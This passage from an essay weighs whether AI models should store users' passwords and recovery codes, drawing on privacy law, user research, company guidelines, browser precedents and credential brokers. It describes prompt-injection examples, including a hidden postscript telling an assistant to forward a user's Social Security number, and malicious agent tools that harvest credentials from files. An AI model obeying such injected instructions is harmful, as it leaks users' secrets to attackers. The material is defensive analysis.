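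A ban on credentials is much wider, and what it covers is less clear, because a string of digits may or may not be a credential. Even a model that always refuses to save passwords might accept a user's claim that something isn't one. LangChain's ban is also only an instruction in a prompt that also tells the model to save what users ask it to save. The word "never" makes it fairly obvious which instruction should take priority, but whether the agent follows it depends on the model. A software filter such as NVIDIA's can't be persuaded to make an exception, but it can miss a credential that looks like any other number.

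Predictability is not always a benefit. An assistant that always refuses to remember passwords will refuse even the Wi-Fi password on a café's chalkboard, which is consistent but unhelpful. The case for a fixed rule is strongest if wrongly remembering a credential is much worse than wrongly refusing to. That is plausible for the seed phrase of a cryptocurrency wallet, but hard to believe for a password the café already displays to its customers.

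### Data minimisation under the GDPR

A provider also has its own reasons to refuse. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. *Data Protection for Organisations*, from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, lists this principle among the duties of any organisation that controls personal data. The clause has the same wording in the UK's version of the law, *Chapter II Principles*. The ICO, the UK regulator, says an organisation should not hold more personal data than it needs for its stated purpose, and should periodically delete what it doesn't need.

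Whether storing a password breaches the data minimization principle depends on what the provider says memory is for. A recovery code does nothing to adapt replies to the user's interests, so a provider that gives this as the purpose should not keep one. If the purpose is to keep what the user asks it to keep, the exact code is necessary, because a vaguer note would be useless. *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Helbing, makes the general point that the principle sets no absolute limit on the amount of data and calls for reviewing that amount against the purpose.

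The same article requires "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", so a provider can't avoid the question by leaving the purpose vague. A company that wants to store credentials on request would be wise to name that as a purpose. If a company says its memory feature is only for personalisation, data minimisation gives it a good argument for refusing.

Article 5 also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Loomba and Leong point out that a memory system can preserve mistakes as effectively as useful information. A saved password becomes outdated as soon as its owner changes it, and the assistant cannot detect the change unless someone mentions it.

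### California's rules on account logins

The *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency, classify an account log-in as sensitive personal information when it is combined with "any required security or access code, password, or credentials" that allow access to the account. The same applies to financial account and card numbers.

Because the definition requires a combination, a note containing only "7730 4821" may fall outside it, but adding the email address the code belongs to would probably bring the note within it. An assistant that tidies its memory by merging two notes about the same account could therefore turn ordinary personal information into sensitive personal information. The definition leaves unclear whether the provider already holds a combination when the code is in a memory and the address is in the user's profile.

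If a stored login does count as sensitive, several duties follow:

- **Necessity.** The provider's collection, use and retention of the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose, *even if the user has consented*. The factors include the minimum information needed, the possible harm to consumers, and safeguards such as encryption or automatic deletion after a set time.
- **Risk assessment.** Before it starts processing sensitive information, a business must weigh the privacy risks against the benefits and document the result, including how long it plans to keep the data. For processing that was already under way when the rules took effect, the deadline is 31 December 2027.
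- **Requests for data.** When consumers formally ask what a business holds about them, it must not disclose an account password. It has to tell them that it holds one and give them a way to confirm that it matches theirs.

The last of these fits badly with an assistant that saves passwords so that it can repeat them. A question in a chat is probably not a formal request for data, and password managers routinely show people their own passwords. But a company that answers formal requests by exporting saved memories would first have to remove any account passwords, which are hard to find in free-text notes.

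None of this bans assistants from storing passwords. CPPA allows a business to use sensitive information to perform services that an average consumer would reasonably expect when requesting them, without offering a right to limit that use. A user who types "remember this password" expects the assistant to remember it. But under the necessity rule, consent alone does not protect the provider.

### Liability after a breach

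California's privacy act lets Californians sue a business over some data breaches, though not for most violations of the act. The right to sue covers breaches that expose a person's email address together with either the password or the answer to a security question, if a thief could use them to get into the account, according to the text reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 16. Personal Information Security Breaches*. The exposure must result from the business's failure to maintain reasonable security.

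The California Consumer Privacy Act sets statutory damages at $100 to $750 per person, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If a breach exposed the email passwords of 10,000 Californians and each recovered statutory damages, the total would be between $1 million and $7.5 million. The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, a page of answers for consumers, explains that people can claim their actual losses instead, and that the business first gets 30 days to fix the violation. The statutory damages would be small for the largest AI companies, but a start-up might not survive them.

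Some limits of this liability are unclear. The Attorney General describes the right to sue as covering stolen information that was not encrypted. But in the statute, "nonencrypted" modifies a separate list of personal information, and the phrase about email addresses and passwords comes after it. Read literally, the statute might let users sue over stolen email passwords even if the provider had encrypted the notes. The statute also may not cover recovery codes, which are not clearly passwords or answers to security questions. And a court would have to decide whether keeping passwords in an assistant's memory is itself a failure of reasonable security.

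A breach would also create work for the provider. Since 2014, California has required businesses to notify people whose login credentials are compromised in a breach, according to Winston & Strawn's *California Expands Breach Notice Requirement to Cover User Names and Passwords* (2013). A provider with passwords scattered through millions of notes would first have to identify whose passwords they were.

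A provider that never saves credentials to memory has fewer to assess and redact, and fewer it could lose. It still has the ones users typed into their chats, and the same laws apply to those transcripts.

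## The case for honouring the request

People who would honour the request think the decision belongs to the user, because the recovery code is the user's and the user will bear most of the loss if it leaks. The user has also clearly asked for the code to be saved. A notes app would save it without a warning, so it seems odd for an assistant to refuse.

An assistant that honours the request can still warn the user first. The argument doesn't cover credentials that an assistant saves without being asked. ChatGPT's leaked 2025 instructions came close to this position because they made an exception for explicit requests. The argument's premises hold in many ordinary cases, but each has exceptions.

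### Whose credential it is and who bears the risk

People use many credentials that aren't theirs alone. A programmer's API key often belongs to an employer, who pays if a thief runs up charges on it. Someone might also ask an assistant to remember a partner's phone PIN and call it "my PIN". The assistant usually has no way to check whose credential it is.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, suggests that Claude handle requests it can't verify by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. If 1,000 people sent the sentence about the email recovery code, nearly all of them would presumably mean their own mailbox. Refusing would do little to stop the few who had got hold of someone else's code, because they could write it on paper.

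Work credentials are a harder case because an employee may be entitled to use a key but not to decide where copies of it go. That decision belongs to the employer, who isn't in the conversation.

When the credential is the user's own, most of the loss from a leak will usually fall on the user, but other people can suffer too. A thief who gets into a mailbox can read what friends and clients wrote in confidence, then write to them in the owner's name asking for money. The provider may also face claims after a breach.

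The argument that users may take risks that fall only on themselves applies best to the seed phrase of a personal cryptocurrency wallet, because a thief who gets it takes only the owner's money. But the loss of a seed phrase is also the hardest to undo of any credential. Anyone who would honour the request must therefore either accept that the assistant should save the phrase for a user who understands the danger and insists, or concede that the size of the loss matters as well as who bears it.

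### What the user means by "remember"

A user may explicitly ask an assistant to save a code without saying how long to keep it. How long they expect the assistant to keep it depends on how they think its memory works.

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, whom they recruited through online questionnaires and paid 100 yuan each. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that software looks up stored text and adds it to the model's prompt.) The semi-structured interviews had set topics but left room to follow up, and used ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the material by theme and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement) before coding the rest.

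Participants described memory in very different ways:

- A substantial group thought it lasted only within a single chat.
- Others thought their conversations went into the model's training data, where other users might come across them.
- A third group, often people with some technical background, thought the system processed what they typed, for example by summarising it or picking out points to keep separately. This is the closest to how saved memories work.
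- Many said they didn't know. One of them was an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

Someone in the first group who types "remember my recovery code" may mean "for the next ten minutes". If the assistant writes the code to persistent memory, it may keep the code for longer than the user intended. Zhang and colleagues warn that believing the memory ends with the chat can give people a false sense of security and lead them to disclose more. An explicit request may therefore be uninformed, but an assistant could correct this mistake in one sentence by telling the user that the note will remain after the chat ends.

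The participants also wanted much more control over memory. One asked to "manually control what is added and what is not", and another wanted to decide after the system had drafted a note. The team suggests holding each proposed note as "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. An assistant that overrides a direct instruction to save something gives the user less control than these participants wanted.

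But the participants often wanted control so that they could keep information out of the assistant's memory. One wanted to withhold ID numbers, bank card numbers and details of Alipay, a payment service. Another doubted that deleting a memory in the app would remove it from the company's database. Nobody quoted in the study mentions passwords. The interviews are decent evidence that people want to choose what an assistant keeps, but they offer hardly any evidence that many would choose to store a password.

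The sample is small, and the team acknowledges that it consists largely of young, well-educated students living under Chinese regulations. Older people who are often locked out of their accounts might have answered differently.

### The comparison with a notes app

A basic notes app only stores what its owner types and displays it when the owner opens the note. An assistant also passes the saved text to a language model that can send emails and open web pages, which exposes a credential to dangers it wouldn't face in a notes app.

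OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives two invented examples of how an assistant could leak a user's US Social Security number. In the first, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarising it. A postscript contains an instruction for the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to an attacker. In the second, a user gives a Social Security number while asking about a tax credit. The assistant then finds a web page that recommends opening a link with the number written into the address. Opening that link could expose the number.

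OpenAI wants the assistant to question the first instruction and to look for a more legitimate source instead of following the second. A model that mishandled either instruction could leak the number without any break-in.

In the tax example, the user had typed the number in the same conversation. A saved recovery code could be exposed the same way months later, after the user has forgotten the note.

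However, refusing to save the code doesn't necessarily keep it away from the model. In the productivity example, the attacker targets the user's email, not the assistant's memory. If the assistant turns down the recovery code and the user puts it in a draft email, an assistant with access to the mailbox could find it there. Some notes apps now have AI features too. The draft is probably a little safer than a saved memory, because the model has to search for it, whereas some memory systems add notes to the prompt automatically. But the difference may be small for a user who has connected an assistant to everything.

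A notes app also returns exactly what the owner typed, while ChatGPT often paraphrases. An assistant that honours the request would at least have to store the characters unchanged and show them to the user to check.

A basic notes app saves passwords without comment because it can't tell a password from other text. An assistant often can, which is a good reason for it to warn the user, but not in itself a reason to refuse.

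In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a user save a payment card once and have an agent shop with it. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino-language edition of its release notes, Wallet supplies a substitute payment credential at checkout, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. The user approves each purchase with a check such as Face ID. OpenAI is thus willing to keep a user's card, but not as text that the agent can read, a precaution that a notes app doesn't need.

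### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about users' choices

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". One of the Spec's general principles is to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as this is "safe and feasible". Under the Spec, the assistant may politely push back when a request runs against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision and refuse only if a higher-ranking instruction requires it to.

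Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by the instructions of the developer who built the application, and then the user's. Guidelines rank lowest, and a user can override them even implicitly. OpenAI prefers to put as many of its own instructions as possible at this lowest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

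If no higher rule covers passwords, an OpenAI model should perhaps warn the user that memory is a poor place for a recovery code, and then save it. But OpenAI can add a system-level ban, and so can a developer at the next level down. An OpenAI model that refused because of LangChain's memory prompt would be following the Model Spec. OpenAI gives developers this latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business to competitors. Competition may limit restrictions that people run into every day, but it's hard to imagine many people changing assistants because one wouldn't save a recovery code.

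The Model Spec mentions credentials in one rule, which forbids a model from pursuing goals of its own such as accumulating "compute, data, credentials, or other resources". An assistant that saves a code because the user asked it to isn't breaking this rule, since it is carrying out an instruction. The rule does prohibit an assistant from collecting credentials it might find useful later. Neither this rule nor the principle of autonomy settles whether storing a password in memory counts as "safe".

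These passages date from the edition of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The listed changes deal mainly with teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance, and none concerns memory or the autonomy of adults. The August update also added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which an assistant would presumably fall short of if it promised to remember a code and then lost it.

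Anthropic's constitution is more explicit about people who take risks with their own interests. It says Claude should pay attention to the user's "right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If someone decides on a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should respect that the choice is theirs. The constitution also lists consent among the factors that affect how much weight a possible harm should get, and gives the example of information that could harm only the person asking for it.

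In the constitution, Askell and colleagues also hold what Claude does on its own judgement to a higher standard than what someone has told it to do. On that view, saving an API key unasked is worse than saving it on request.

The constitution also lists overcautious behaviours that Anthropic wants Claude to avoid. Claude shouldn't refuse a reasonable request by citing unlikely harms, or be condescending about people's ability to make informed decisions. It shouldn't quietly do less than the user asked, either. If it saved only "User has an email recovery code" and left out the digits, it would have to tell the user.

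Three other parts of the constitution give less support to honouring the request:

- **Vulnerability.** Claude should take more care in consumer products, where vulnerable people are more likely to be present.
- **Reliance.** Acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Somebody who learned how memory works might not endorse relying on it for the only copy of a recovery code.
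- **Firm rules.** Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, but accepts rules where mistakes are very costly, where a model's judgement may not be robust, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. A supporter of *always refuse* could argue that all of these apply to passwords.

The constitution's chapters on helpfulness and avoiding harm don't mention passwords or saved memories, so applying them to a recovery code takes some interpretation. On their own, they support saving the code after a brief warning. But Anthropic ranks its more specific guidelines above general helpfulness, because the company may know about legal or practical problems that aren't visible to a model in one conversation.

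In Anthropic's memory product, Claude won't save a government ID number even if the user asks, although the number belongs to the user at least as much as a password does. Evidently Anthropic doesn't think ownership and an explicit request are always enough reason to save something. It hasn't said that they are enough for a password, or explained why they would be.

### Websites that tried to stop people saving passwords

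Browser makers faced a similar question about whether the website or the user should decide if a password is saved. A web developer can add `autocomplete="off"` to a form, which tells the browser not to remember what people type there. Banks and other sites put it on their login pages, and for years browsers did not offer to save passwords there. From 2013, Internet Explorer, Chrome and Firefox each began to ignore the instruction for login fields and let the user choose whether to save the password.

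Chromium's concerns about password strength and user control are linked. A developer could think that banning saved passwords made customers safer when it actually pushed them towards passwords simple enough to memorise.

The point about control applies fairly well to AI assistants. A company that builds an assistant and forbids it to save passwords is deciding for the user, much as the bank's web developer did. Like the bank, the company may be acting partly to limit its own liability.

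The point about password strength applies only partly to assistants. An assistant that remembers a long random password also spares the user from memorising it. But a browser's password manager is built for the purpose and checks the site's address before filling in a password, whereas an assistant that prints one in a chat leaves the user to paste it anywhere, including into a convincing fake of their bank's login page. The browser precedent is therefore a good argument against letting someone else override a user's choice to save a password, but a weaker one for saving it in an assistant's memory.

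### Websites that blocked pasting

Some sites went further and stopped people pasting into the password box. The security researcher Troy Hunt quotes a tweet in which British Gas, an energy supplier, told a customer that it would lose its "security certificate" if it allowed pasting, and that it could be exposed to a "brute force" attack, in which someone tries huge numbers of passwords. Hunt found this absurd, since such an attacker would be unlikely to paste in guesses by hand. He calls the ban an example of the cobra effect, where a remedy makes the original problem worse.

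In January 2017 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's advisory body on cyber security, published a blog post, "Let them paste passwords", that also opposed bans on pasting passwords. *Pasting of passwords improves security, says National Cyber Security Centre* (Hill, 2017) reports that the post described the ban as a "best practice" idea with "a common sense instant appeal" that no longer made sense. The post's opening, reproduced in the forum thread *Password Security Issues*, says that organisations often give no reason for the ban, and that when they do, the reason is "security".

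According to UKAuthority, a news site about public services, the NCSC argues that people already have too many passwords to cope with and that password managers help. The NCSC also argues that if a site blocks pasting, its customers are more likely to reuse a password from another site, choose one that is easy to guess, or write it down.

The NCSC wanted sites to let customers paste passwords mainly because it expected this to make them safer, rather than because they had a right to decide. For an AI assistant, the same argument depends on what users do with a password after the assistant refuses to remember it.

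The risks also differ, because a pasted password typically stays on the clipboard only briefly while the user moves it from a password manager to a website, whereas a saved memory may last for years. But the NCSC's suspicion of restrictions that sound secure still applies. "We don't store passwords, for your security" has the same instant appeal as the ban on pasting, and a company that says it should be able to explain how the policy makes the user safer.

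### People who cannot rely on their own memory

A person with dementia, a brain injury or a learning disability may be unable to memorise even one password, and many other people struggle with dozens. NCSC's *The logic behind three random words* calls the traditional advice that people must memorise their passwords "poor".

Lee (2020) forwarded the NCSC's advice on pasting to the cognitive accessibility task force of the W3C, which sets web standards. Version 2.2 of the W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines*, published in 2023, includes a criterion called Accessible Authentication. Under it, no step of a login may depend on a "cognitive function test", such as remembering a password or copying out characters, unless the site offers another way to log in or something that helps the user complete the test. Tests based on recognising objects, or pictures and other content that the user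 supplied, are exempt.

A site can meet the criterion by letting a password manager fill in the form or by letting the user paste. A site that blocks both and offers no other way in would generally fail.

The criterion establishes that nobody should lose access to an account because they can't remember a string of characters. It applies to the site where someone logs in and doesn't oblige an assistant to store anything, nor does it give a reason to prefer an assistant if a person can comfortably use a password manager. But some people may find password managers hard to use. Many require a master password, which is one more thing to remember, although a fingerprint or face scan can often replace it day to day. Asking aloud, "What's the code for my email?" is simpler than finding the right entry in a list, and it may be the only method that someone who already talks to an assistant every day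 will use.

An assistant can't tell which users have a condition that makes codes hard to remember, and those users shouldn't have to disclose a diagnosis to get a code saved. A rule that helps them would therefore have to apply to everyone who asks. If assistants always refuse, people who can't remember a code have to store it somewhere else and remember where they put it.

Some of these users are also easier to deceive. A caller pretending to be from the bank could persuade someone with dementia to ask the assistant for a password and read it out. The same caller could get it from a notebook by the phone, but an assistant might hold every password the person has and find the right one in seconds. The accessibility argument still shows that a refusal can do real harm. A chat assistant's memory would need to be tested as a remedy with the people concerned, alongside simpler password managers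 and help from a trusted relative.

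## The case for declining the secret and offering another way

Someone who asks an assistant to remember a recovery code wants to get back into their email if the normal login fails. The *redirect* position is that if the assistant can help the user do this without saving the code to memory, refusing to save it causes little inconvenience and leaves one fewer copy that could leak.

How much a refusal inconveniences the user depends on what the assistant offers instead. The assistant could remember where the code is stored, help the user put it in a password manager, or use a credential broker to log in. A provider could also build encrypted memory, or let the assistant save the code after a warning and delete it on a set date. The last two still put the secret in memory, so they are compromises with the position that the assistant should *honour the request*.

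### Remembering where the secret is

A pointer is a note of where a credential is kept, such as "The email recovery codes are in the blue folder." It requires no new software and suits codes that the user has already printed. An attacker in another country who gets into the assistant's memory learns where the codes are but can't open the folder to read them.

A pointer also avoids some of the problems with assistant memory. ChatGPT tends to paraphrase what it remembers, which would ruin a code but not "the blue folder in the desk". The pointer stays correct if the user replaces the codes and puts the new ones in the same folder, but it becomes wrong if the user moves the folder without telling the assistant. It also doesn't help when the user is far from the folder.

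Saving where a secret is kept is riskier than saving nothing but safer than saving the secret itself. A housemate who opens the assistant on an unlocked laptop and reads that a code is in a certain folder no longer has to search the whole flat, but still has to reach the folder. If the assistant had saved the code, the housemate wouldn't need the folder at all. For a cryptocurrency seed phrase, saving nothing is probably better, because a thief who had a few minutes alone with the paper could take everything in the wallet.

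A note that points to a digital file offers less protection. If the file is in the user's cloud storage and the assistant has permission to search that storage, a prompt injection could lead the assistant from the note to the file and then to the code.

### Handing the secret to a password manager

Users can carry a password manager with them, which they usually don't do with a folder. The assistant can explain how to add an entry and then remember only that the code is there. The user will normally have to copy the code into the manager.

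1Password, which makes a password manager, lists several limits that still apply when an AI-driven browser triggers its autofill:

- The browser extension fills in a login only on the website saved with it.
- It gives access to one item at a time and has no command for exporting the whole vault.
- It fills in nothing while it is locked.

1Password acknowledges that a malicious subdomain or a compromised part of a genuine site could still expose a login, even when a password manager checks that the website matches.

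The user has to set up the password manager, learn to use it and often remember a master password. If they need their email to get into the manager, and the recovery code stored there to get into their email, they could lose access to both. Keeping the code next to the email password also means that one break-in exposes both. Paper avoids these two problems, so it suits this code better than it suits most passwords.

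### Letting a credential broker log in

Some users want the assistant to remember a password so that it can log in for them. A credential broker can handle the login without giving the language model access to the password, much as ChatGPT Wallet lets an agent shop without access to the real card number.

1Password released a broker for Claude in July 2026. Before that, according to *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026), users whose agent reached a login page had to either give it the password or do the task themselves. Giving it the password is a common shortcut, according to 1Password (2026), but the agent may save a copy for next time in a place the user can't control.

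Before the first login, the user connects the two desktop apps. The 1Password app checks the digital signature on the Claude app to confirm that Anthropic published it, and the user approves the connection. 1Password's security documentation then describes the following sequence, which would apply if the user asked Claude to check the status of an Amazon order:

1. **Session.** Claude starts a task and gives it an identifier. 1Password creates cryptographic keys for that session alone, and every later request has to prove that it comes from the session holding them.
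2. **Request.** At the login page, Claude asks for access to the site and can add a short reason. 1Password treats the request as an unverified claim. It uses the text to search for matching logins and displays it as plain text, so that a malicious request can't imitate 1Password's own interface.
3. **Approval.** The 1Password app shows the user which login it proposes to use. The user can approve it, choose another or refuse.
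4. **Delivery.** The app sends the approved login through an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension, which holds it in encrypted form and never writes it to disk.
5. **Login.** Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks the web address, fills in the login, submits the form and confirms that the submission went through. If it fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again.
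6. **Afterwards.** Claude learns whether the login succeeded and continues with the task. The extension discards its copy when the task ends or the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest.

Claude can see the approved item's title, the username or email address, and the websites saved with it, but not the password or any one-time code. If a user put a PIN in the title, as in "Bank, PIN 4821", Claude would see it.

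The 1Password extension also hides its interface in any tab that Claude controls, so Claude can't click through it to reach other logins. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, this protection is on by default, even for people who haven't connected 1Password to Claude.

These descriptions come from the companies that offer the product, but 1Password is fairly open about the remaining risks. Malicious software running under the user's account on the Mac could interfere with the protections. Once the extension submits a password, the website and any script on the page can read it. The broker also doesn't control what Claude does after logging in. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, notes that a company can fix software bugs, but no patch removes the authority an agent has while it works. An agent that follows a hidden instruction could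 misuse a signed-in mailbox even if it never had the password.

A broker also can't replace a saved password in every case. It lets the assistant use a password without saving or repeating it, but the user with the recovery code may want the assistant to repeat it. Anthropic lists only logins and one-time codes as supported items. Those one-time codes are the short-lived ones that an app generates for a normal login, while a recovery code is for when the normal login fails. That user could keep the recovery code in 1Password but would have to open the vault and read it.

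The setup is also demanding. 1Password requires a Mac, two desktop apps and two browser extensions, and Anthropic restricts the beta to paid plans. The broker doesn't support passkeys (which replace passwords with a cryptographic key), and it may not work on sites where people sign in through Google or another account.

In October 2026, 1Password announced a wider version for other companies' agents, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. Claude asks for new approval in each session, but 1Password warns that other agents may ask more or less often.

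### Encrypting the memory itself

Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that ordinary encryption stops protecting a note when a model processes it, because the text then sits unencrypted in the computer's working memory. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by processing the data in an enclave, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it.

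Google uses this approach in Private AI Compute, its cloud system for running Gemini models on sensitive data. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the system's original version discarded a user's data at the end of each session, so an attacker who broke in later would find nothing from earlier ones. The system therefore couldn't remember anything between sessions.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory that would work across a user's devices. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, sets out the design:

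1. Google keeps each user's information in a separate encrypted store, and only the user's own devices hold the keys.
2. The device checks that the server is running genuine, unaltered software, then opens an encrypted channel to an enclave.
3. The enclave briefly decrypts the information, processes the request, saves anything new and encrypts it all again.

If this works as planned, neither Google's staff nor anyone who stole the stored data could read a recovery code in that memory. That would answer much of the complaint that assistant memory isn't a vault. It would also be a big change from the ordinary Gemini app, where Google sends some chats to human reviewers.

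Encrypted memory keeps a secret from the provider, but the model would still read the code as plain text inside the enclave and could put it in a reply or a web address. Keeping the secret from the model is the job of a broker, so someone mainly worried about prompt injection would gain little from Google's design.

Keeping the keys only on the user's devices is a particular problem for recovery codes, because people often need one after losing a phone. If that phone held the only key, the user would lose the memory too, unless Google provided another way to restore it.

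The design will also need outside testing. NCC Group, a security company, assessed the original system in 2025, before Google added memory. *Google launches Private AI Compute* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that NCC Group found timing differences in the relay that hides users' internet addresses. Under certain conditions, these differences could reveal users' identities, but not the content of their data. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users would make the signal hard to pick out.

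*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hardware-protected memory that several agents could share. It argues that people otherwise have to choose between convenient central storage and safer private storage. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes an isolated vault that Google designed to protect personal data on phones even if an attacker takes over the operating system.

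Google describes the uses of its cloud memory as possibilities, not current features, so an assistant can't yet offer it to someone who wants to store a code.

### Saving it after a warning, with an expiry date

An assistant could also save the secret after the user reads a specific warning, confirms the request and chooses a deletion date. Claude already shows a notice when it saves a sensitive topic, and the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to approve notes before the assistant stored them. The deletion date would limit how long a mistake could last.

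The warning should name the credential and what could go wrong with it, so that the user has something to decide. For example, the assistant could say "Anyone who opens your account could read this door code, and I could reveal it by mistake. Keep it until Sunday?" rather than "Sensitive information may be stored."

A user's confirmation is harder to fake when it is given in a separate prompt from the application, like the one 1Password shows before releasing a login, than when it is given in the chat. If the model interprets the user's reply in the chat, a prompt injection might cause it to treat the request as already approved.

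An expiry date works well for the door code of a holiday cottage but badly for a recovery code, because nobody knows in advance when they will need it. If a note expires after 90 days and the user loses access to their account on day 91, they might be worse off than if the assistant had refused, because they might have relied on the note and thrown away their paper copy. 1Password can discard a login after nine hours because the original stays in the vault. An assistant may be holding the only copy, so it would at least need to remind the user before the note expires.

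The deletion also has to work, and Goel and colleagues found that it often doesn't. A developer would do better to have the storage software remove the note automatically than to rely on the model to delete it. Even then, the original message would still be in the transcript after the deletion date the user chose.

### A good reply and a poor one

Suppose a user writes, "Remember that my email recovery code is 7730 4821", to an assistant whose developer doesn't allow it to store credentials. A poor reply might be:

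> I'm sorry, but for your security I can't store sensitive information such as passwords or codes. I suggest keeping it somewhere safe.

This is polite, and the first sentence may even be accurate. But the user could easily conclude that the assistant no longer has the code. "Somewhere safe" is also no help to a person who was trying to find such a place. A better reply would be:

> I haven't saved that code to memory. It's still in this chat, though, so I may be able to find it later, and so could anyone who gets into your account here. If you can still log in to your email, you can create a new recovery code in its security settings. That normally cancels the old one, so the copy in this chat will stop working. I'd write the new code on paper rather than paste it here. If you tell me where you put the paper, I can remember that for you.

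Replacing the code protects the user more thoroughly than deleting the chat, because it makes every existing copy of the old code useless. It also takes only a few minutes while the user still has access. The assistant's offer at the end gives the user most of what they asked for.

The first sentence has to be true, however, so the developer must apply the same rule to any background process that writes memories.

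The alternative an assistant offers should depend on the credential. Advice that suits a recovery code would be excessive for a Wi-Fi password and too weak for a seed phrase.

| Credential in the request | Next step to suggest | What the assistant could remember |
|---|---|---|
| Home Wi-Fi password | Write it on a card near the router | Where the card is |
| Bank PIN | Check whether the bank's app can display it, or change it to one that is easier to remember | How to look it up |
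| Email password | Save it in a password manager, and change it if someone else may have access to the chat | Which password manager the user has |
| Email recovery code | Create a new one and keep it on paper | Where the paper is |
| API key | Cancel it, issue another and put that in a vault for software secrets | The name of the entry in the vault |
| Cryptocurrency seed phrase | Treat it as leaked: move the funds to a new wallet and write the new phrase by hand | Preferably nothing |

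The advice to move the funds makes sense even when the owner has shared the seed phrase only with an assistant, because the owner can't change the phrase and a copy now exists on a company's servers. Moving the funds costs little compared with losing them.

### Users who can't use the alternative

Telling someone to put a password in their password manager is just a refusal if they don't have one. A person who has only a phone can't use 1Password for Claude either. Paper is cheap and familiar, but it works poorly for someone who can't read print, moves between temporary homes or lives with a person they don't trust.

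An assistant can avoid some of these failures by first asking, "Do you already use a password manager, or would paper be easier?" If neither suits the user, it could suggest asking a trusted relative to keep the credential, or using a pointer that means nothing to anyone else. It shouldn't require the user to explain a disability or a difficult home.

Sometimes none of the suggested alternatives will work. A supporter of *redirect* then has to decide whether the assistant should save the credential after a warning or leave the user with nowhere to put it. Supporters who let the assistant save it concede that its memory is sometimes the best place available, at least for a credential that the user can replace. If the assistant still declines, *redirect* is the same as *always refuse* for that user, however helpful the wording.

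### Secrets in files that the agent can read

Programmers often keep API keys in a `.env` file, a plain text file of settings that a program reads when it starts. An assistant that declines to remember a key may well suggest putting it there. The key then stays out of the assistant's memory, but an assistant working as an agent may still be able to read the file.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines malicious tools, add-ons that a user installs without knowing what they do and that an agent then runs as part of its work. A tool inherits the agent's access to files on the device, including its memory and the `.env` file. Of the 13 malicious behaviours in the study, one is searching that file for credentials and another is using them to make unauthorised requests, which the owner may have to pay for.

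In one experiment, researchers used coding models to write 1,300 malicious tools and hid malicious code in another 5,727 real ones. With the commercial models they tested, each working malicious tool cost about 1.3 to 3.3 US cents on average to make. Existing detectors missed many of the malicious tools and also flagged harmless ones. The experiment didn't measure how often people install a malicious tool.

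Moving a key from the chat to a `.env` file can even make it easier to steal. According to Hu and colleagues, a tool usually can't see the user's messages unless the agent passes them on, but it can read files. The `.env` file still has some advantages over saved memory. It can stay on the programmer's own machine, and memory software won't add its contents to a prompt just because they seem relevant.

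A better suggestion is a vault that releases the key only when a program needs it. Cohen and Culea mention a separate 1Password product for developers and argue that software should receive secrets at the moment of use and only for the task at hand. A malicious tool would then find no key stored in a file, though it might still capture the key while another program is using it.

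## Is a refusal paternalistic?

A user whose assistant won't save a recovery code may feel treated like a child, even if the assistant suggests a good alternative. Paternalism means overriding or replacing a person's choice for their own good. Philosophers disagree about what counts as paternalism, including whether refusing to help someone does.

Paternalism isn't always wrong, since parents rightly make many choices for small children. But John Stuart Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who would interfere with an adult of sound mind, as the philosopher Gerald Dworkin explains in *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a ban on saving passwords is paternalistic, the provider owes its adult users a good reason for it.

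### Dworkin's three conditions

Dworkin's definition covers omissions as well as actions. One person is paternalistic towards another if what they do, or fail to do, meets three conditions:

1. **Interference.** It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. **No consent.** They do it without the other person's consent.
3. **The person's good.** They do it only because they believe it will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good.

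Dworkin calls interference the "trickiest" condition to capture, and it is also the one a refusal least clearly meets. His clear cases include threatening physical force, lying, withholding information that someone has a right to, and imposing requirements. A user whose assistant declines to save a code can still write it on paper or put it in a notes app. Dworkin's closest example to such a refusal is a wife who hides her sleeping pills so that her potentially suicidal husband can't use them. He asks whether she has limited her husband's liberty but doesn't answer.

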